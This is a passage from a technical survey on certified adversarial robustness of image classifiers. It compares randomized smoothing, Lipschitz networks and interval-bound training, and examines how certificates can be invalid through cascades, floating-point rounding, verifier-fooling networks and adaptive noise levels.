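The trend cannot continue for long. Going from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to 300 million would take about 12.6 doublings, which would add 63 points at this rate. A network that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points.

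A newer method may therefore rank higher because it used more generated images for training. Such images are also a less obvious form of extra data than new photographs, because the generator may have been trained only on the original training set.

### Smoothing with pretrained denoisers

Smoothed classifiers can draw on even more outside training. A second network, the denoiser, can remove the noise from each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. The smoothing theorem also applies to the two networks combined, and neither has to be trained for robustness.

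The best denoisers come from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced this use in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), reaching a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Their method chooses the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ and removes all the noise at once.

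Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, identified a weakness in this approach. If e is the noise added to the image x, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ê is the denoiser's estimate of it, the classifier receives

x + σ(e − ê)

Any error in the estimate remains in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised images grew with the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore searched for noise that the denoiser handled badly and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the highest certified accuracies so far for ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

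*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which varies the noise level between images, also uses diffusion denoisers. One smoothed classifier picks the level, and another uses it to label the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports improvements of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image.

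These are relative improvements, so an increase of 15.6% from a certified accuracy of 60% would be 9.4 percentage points. By contrast, the 8% gain that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt on ImageNet is in percentage points. The rise from 14.2% to 22.4% is a relative improvement of 58%.

Pretrained parts make it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the certificate. The experiments in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) use a pretrained classifier with a clean accuracy of 88.6% on ImageNet, while the largest LipNeXt network has 57.0%. A smoothed classifier built on the stronger network can get many images wrong because of the added noise and still have higher certified accuracy. This is a practical advantage, since Lipschitz networks cannot reuse ordinary pretrained classifiers in the same way, but it does not show that smoothing would do better if both methods had the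 same data and computation.

Smoothing was ahead on ImageNet even without pretrained parts. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, so their accuracy at the smaller radius of 36/255 is at least 49%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. At a radius of 1, the survey leaderboard lists 45% for smoothing, about twice LipNeXt's 22.4%.

### Certainty and cost

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with smoothing in an appendix, but they give no certified accuracies for smoothing there. They object that a small share of smoothing's certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be false, which they consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. They add that reducing this share takes many more noisy copies.

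Reducing α from 0.001 to one in ten million without lowering the cap on the certified radius takes only about 233,000 copies instead of 100,000. Someone who requires absolute certainty still cannot use smoothing, but a user who already accepts other small risks, such as hardware faults, may accept a failure probability this small.

The second objection is the cost, and here the difference is much larger:

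| Family | To label an image | To certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz networks | one evaluation | the same evaluation |
| Networks trained with interval bounds | one evaluation | up to 1,000 seconds in recent benchmarks |
| Randomized smoothing | 100 to 10,000 evaluations | usually 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations |

The middle row matters for systems that need robust labels but no certificate for each input. Such a system can run a network trained with interval bounds at full speed and rely on the certified accuracy from the test set. A smoothed classifier, however, needs noisy copies of the input to produce every label, even without a certificate.

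The amount of computation also depends on the size of the network. Evaluating a network with two billion parameters once takes far more computation than evaluating a small network once, but usually less than evaluating the small network thousands of times. Using a diffusion denoiser requires running a second network on every noisy copy, and choosing the noise level with *Dual Randomized Smoothing* adds about 60% to the computation for each prediction.

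Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images because certification takes so long. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class. With a sample that size and a certified accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 6.2 percentage points. Lipschitz certificates take so little computation that it is practical to test the whole validation set.

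### A comparison of two CIFAR-10 results

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 is more robust than the seven-layer convolutional network trained with MTL-IBP that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| | LipNeXt | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 81.7% | 66.04% |
| Clean accuracy | 92.7% | 83.54% |
| Norm and radius | ℓ2, 36/255 | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
| Generated training images | yes | apparently none |
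| Method of proof | Lipschitz constant | branch and bound |
| Time limit per image | not needed | 1,000 seconds |

LipNeXt is 15.7 points ahead, but several things have to be equal before this means anything:

1. **Norm and radius.** To cover an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a LipNeXt certificate must reach an ℓ2 radius of 111/255. The network certifies 55.8% of the images at 108/255, so at most 55.8% of them can have a converted certificate at ℓ∞ 2/255. MTL-IBP is then at least 10 points ahead. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, so the MTL-IBP result says nothing about 36/255.
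2. **Training data.** Without generated images, the best LipNeXt figure at 36/255 is 73.2%. A fair test would either remove these images or train the MTL-IBP network on them too.
3. **Size.** LipNeXt has 512 million parameters. Enlarging the MTL-IBP network might not close the gap, since a wider version had a higher clean accuracy of 85.37% but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%.
4. **Verification effort.** The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the MTL-IBP network and 14.33% for the wider version. With unlimited time, their certified accuracies could rise to at most 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network may even be the more robust of the two. More time would not change a Lipschitz certificate, although a tighter bound might.
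5. **Clean accuracy.** The comparison should use the Pareto front of each method, or at least networks with similar clean accuracy.
6. **Images and training runs.** Both networks should face the same test images, and each method needs several training runs.

Converted certificates understate robustness, so even the first step does not prove that the MTL-IBP network is more robust in the ℓ∞ norm. Running the same strong attacks on both networks, in both norms, would add upper bounds on their robust accuracy and might show which network is more robust in each norm.

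The choice depends on the perturbations a user expects. If an attacker changes every pixel value by 2/255, the image moves an ℓ2 distance of 111/255. The MTL-IBP network's guarantee covers this change, but LipNeXt's guarantee at 36/255 does not. If the attacker changes a single pixel value by 30/255, only LipNeXt's guarantee covers the change.

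## Certificates that turn out to be invalid

A reported certified accuracy can be far above robust accuracy if some of the proofs behind it are invalid for the classifier that actually runs, and this error can raise a method's ranking. Researchers have found invalid certificates for combinations of networks, for networks run in ordinary computer arithmetic, and for some kinds of smoothing.

### Cascades of certified networks

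Wong, Metzen and colleagues, who introduced the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, also combined their networks into cascades. A cascade runs several networks in a fixed order, each with its own verifier. It returns the label of the first network whose verifier certifies the prediction, and treats that label as certified. If no verifier does, it returns the last network's label without a certificate.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even when all the individual networks' certificates are valid. Their counterexample needs only two models. Suppose the input is a single number and ε = 0.1. Model 1 returns A below 0.45 and B above it, and model 2 does the same with a threshold of 0.65.

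| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | B, no certificate | A, certified | A, "certified" |
| 0.56 | B, certified | A, no certificate | B, "certified" |

At 0.50, model 1 has no certificate because its label changes at 0.45, so the cascade uses model 2. At 0.56, model 1 returns B everywhere between 0.46 and 0.66, so it has a valid certificate and the cascade uses its label. The two inputs are 0.06 apart, but the cascade gives them different labels and certifies both.

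Each certificate guarantees the label of one network, but the cascade may switch to another network. Trying several verifiers on the same network, as Maleki and colleagues did, avoids this problem because all the proofs are about one classifier.

Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained. The attack searches the ball for an input at which the earlier networks lose their certificates and a network with a different label takes over. These are some of the results:

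| Setting | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, small networks | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3, large networks | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58, large networks | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, large networks | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, small networks | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
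| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255, residual networks | 51.65% | 58.65% | 56.68% |

In the first row, robust accuracy is at least 85 points below the claimed figure. The gaps on CIFAR-10 are much smaller, but the true gaps may be larger because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack's search used a substitute for the verifier that takes less compute. On one MNIST cascade, using the real verifier lowered accuracy under attack from 7.67% to 4.93%.

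Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always below the certified accuracy of its best single network. Their results show this in only 7 of 15 settings, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cascades may be more robust than their best single network, but nobody has proved it.

The repair is to have each network vote for its label. The ensemble certifies the winning label only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one other label. In the worst case, every uncertified network switches to that other label somewhere in the ball, but the certified networks cannot switch. With three networks, two certified votes for the same label are therefore enough.

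Voting can raise certified accuracy. If three networks each certify 50 of 100 images, and each pair has 25 of these in common, the ensemble certifies 75. But Wong and colleagues trained each later network in their cascades only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so the networks certify few of the same images. For the large CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255, certified accuracy was 18.07% with equal votes. When Mangal and colleagues instead learned the weight of each vote, the first network received 99.4% of the weight. Certified accuracy was then 52.65%, the same as for the best single network, so the repair removed the whole claimed gain of 12 points.

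Training three networks independently did not help either. They overlapped too much, and at a radius of 2/255 an equal vote among them certified 43.48% of the images, compared with 46.43% for the best single network.

An error this large would change a ranking. The claimed 64.87% would take second place on the survey leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while 52.65% would miss the top five. The error does not affect the comparisons by Mao and colleagues and by Kaulen and colleagues, because they certify single networks.

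### How rounding can invalidate a proof

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. In the common 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when a program works from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If the program subtracts first, it gets 2020.

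Rounding inside the verifier can turn a slightly negative margin into a positive one. Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic may prove a statement that is true of the network in exact arithmetic but false of the program that runs it. The program's rounding errors depend on the hardware and on the order in which it adds numbers, and that order can vary when many processors share the work.

### Networks built to deceive the verifier

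*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built to exploit a rounding error. One of its units computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The network adds the terms in an order that gives the correct answer, 1. The verifier relies on an optimisation program that may add them in a different order and get 0, and the verifier then treats the unit as always inactive.

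They used this unit as a hidden switch in the small MNIST network whose robust accuracy Tjeng and colleagues had measured as 95.62%. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch shifts every predicted digit by one. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker can always turn on the switch within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The true robust accuracy was therefore 0%, but Tjeng and colleagues' verifier still reported 95.62%.

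Zombori and colleagues also found a repair that takes little computation. It adds tiny random changes to the weights before verification, so the two copies of ω don't cancel exactly. Their difference is far larger than 1, so the result no longer depends on rounding. With relative changes of up to one part in a billion, the original MNIST network kept its clean accuracy of 98.11% and the same verification result on every test image.

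In the network with the switch, these changes permanently disable the switch about half the time, and the altered network is then safe to approve. In a case where the switch still worked, the verifier found the problem on 98.3% of the test images. This repair works against this construction, but others may need different repairs.

Randomized smoothing can fail in a different way. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used a base classifier that checks whether

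(x − a) + a = x

This is always true in exact arithmetic but can be false in floating-point arithmetic. Even there, it is nearly always true if x came from adding noise to a, so the classifier can distinguish noisy copies of a by their last digits.

With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a passed the check, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns different labels to these two inputs, which are 0.82 apart. Standard smoothing nevertheless certifies a radius of 1.9 around a.

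The proof of the smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noise distributions around nearby images, but in floating-point arithmetic that overlap can almost disappear. Voráček and Hein found that a pixel value can be changed by at most 2/255 in such a way that a noisy copy of the original value has at most a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the changed value. If this holds for half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance for the whole image is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Even 100,000 noisy copies would then probably include none that could have come from the changed image.

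Voráček and Hein extended the check to whole images and built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. On 1,000 test images, its certified accuracy was 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

### Failures in ordinarily trained networks

These constructions show that a dishonest designer could fake a certified accuracy. Accidental failures in ordinary networks are harder to find.

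Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained networks with certified accuracies of 94.63% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 44.73% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They chose 32 certified test images from each data set and darkened each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They then looked for an adversarial example near each darkened image, using five standard programs for running the network.

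The attacks succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. They succeeded most often against a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, in 32 of 64 cases. But none of the successful attacks involved an original test image, so they did not show that the networks' certified accuracies were wrong. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left some margin for rounding errors.

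Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, did find failures at unaltered test images. They moved each MNIST image in tiny steps until the network's label for it changed, then ran a complete verifier on the original image with exactly that distance as the radius. A sound verifier would never certify a ball of that radius, because it contains the image whose label changed. For an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8%. For a network whose hidden layers could have only positive weights, the share was 60.8%.

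Rounding in the measured distance may explain part of these figures, since some of the examples could lie just outside the ball. When Jin and colleagues attacked random linear classifiers, they succeeded about half the time with ordinary distance calculations, but only about 5% of the time when they required proof that the example was inside the ball.

Jin and colleagues placed each radius at the image's own decision boundary, where a tiny error matters most. At a fixed radius, such an error matters only for images whose boundary lies almost exactly there, so a share of 15.8% does not mean that certified accuracy is too high by that much.

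A rough calculation shows that rounding errors invalidate few certificates. The CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 78.82% and a certified accuracy of 64.41% at radius 2/255. If certified accuracy falls steadily between radius 0 and 2/255, overstating every radius by one millionth would add about 0.2 images out of 10,000 to the certified count. Errors of this size would not change the ranking of ordinary networks, except perhaps when two results differ by a single image.

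The evidence that smoothing certificates can be invalid is disputed. Jin and colleagues reported breaking up to 21% of smoothing certificates on MNIST, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They pointed out that the attack seemed to accept a simple majority of noisy votes as the smoothed label, and that it tried many candidates. Some of the apparent adversarial examples could therefore have been due to random sampling error.

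### Repairs for rounding errors

Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a slightly larger radius than the one reported, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not guarantee that the reported radius is valid, because the size of the error depends on the network. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with extreme values for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

Interval arithmetic gives a real guarantee. The program replaces each number with a small range that contains the exact value, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the range it computes for the radius. When Jin and colleagues used this method on random linear classifiers, their attack never succeeded. For ordinary networks, the ranges should usually be narrow enough to leave certified accuracy almost unchanged.

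Some bound propagation programs already track rounding errors in this way. Complete verifiers are harder to repair because they also depend on large floating-point optimisation programs. Solving the problem in exact arithmetic would probably be too slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also used exact arithmetic. Cautious rounding is more practical, but the proof must still cover the method used to run the network. Switching to a faster convolution method or lower precision could invalidate the certificate.

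Lipschitz networks have an advantage here because a small Lipschitz constant limits how much rounding errors grow as they pass through the layers. Voráček and Hein expect the errors to be very small and easy to track during an ordinary evaluation, which is the setting Murray studies.

For smoothing, Voráček and Hein round every noisy pixel value to a multiple of 1/255 before the network receives it. They sample the rounded values directly, using random integers, so the method doesn't depend on the accuracy of a Gaussian noise generator. In the example with a = 210/255, the certified radius falls to 0.6 and no longer reaches the input with the other label.

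On ordinary networks, the fix barely changes certified accuracy or running time. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy changed by at most 1 percentage point at any listed radius, and it sometimes rose. Certification took 9.87 seconds per image with the fix and 9.82 without it. On ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies, it took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65.

These times require the same noise for every image. With new noise for each image, they rise to 32 and 129 seconds. Sharing noise changes neither the reliability of each certificate nor the expected number of false ones. But one unlucky draw can then affect many images at once, so the lower bound of Cohen and colleagues, which assumes independent failures, no longer applies directly.

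Since the sound method gives almost the same results, published rankings of ordinary smoothed classifiers would probably stay the same.

### Broken assumptions in smoothing

The smoothing theorem also assumes that the noise level is the same throughout the ball. A system that chooses a separate noise level for each image can produce false certificates even if its arithmetic and probabilities are exact.

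Suppose the input is a single number, and the base classifier returns B between 0.8 and 1.2 and A everywhere else. A rule chooses σ = 1 at the input 0 and σ = 0.1 at the input 1:

| Input | σ | Most likely label | Its probability | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | 0.903 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.1 | B | 0.954 | 0.17 |

According to the certificate at 0, the label is A up to a distance of 1.30, but the system returns B at a distance of 1. If σ were 1 at both inputs, the label at 1 would be A with probability 0.84, as the theorem guarantees.

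Using a single noise level for all inputs fixes this problem but lowers certified accuracy at some radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* instead proves that the noise level stays constant within each certified ball, but its method needs more computation. If a method chooses the noise level separately for each test image without such a proof, its results do not belong in a ranking of certified accuracy, because its lead may come entirely from false certificates.

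The theorem also requires that the base classifier's output not depend on earlier inputs. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. CERTIFY makes 100,100 calls per image, so it would certify the first ten images as class 0 and every later image as class 1, whatever they show. Resetting the program before each call prevents this without affecting the certified accuracy of an ordinary network, which stores nothing about earlier inputs.

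### Testing verifiers with known counterexamples

A verifier can also contain programming errors. Jia and Rinard mention that Reluplex and the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues have occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks, and that the latter has returned invalid numbers for networks with some weights removed.

Such errors are easy to miss because, for most images, nobody knows whether the network is actually robust. A false proof is detected only if someone finds a counterexample, and attacks have usually already failed on the images that a verifier certifies.

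Planting the counterexamples in advance solves this problem. In the MNIST network with the hidden switch, every correctly classified image has a known counterexample within the radius, so a verifier that certifies any of these images has an error. Passing this test does not prove that a verifier is sound, because a different network might trigger a different error.

Another safeguard is to count an image only if two independently written verifiers both certify it. For the two verifiers that Mao and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, requiring agreement would have lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.15 points. A drop of that size could reverse a lead of 0.1 points between two methods, but not a lead of several points. Requiring agreement would not catch an error that both programs share, such as treating the network's arithmetic as exact.
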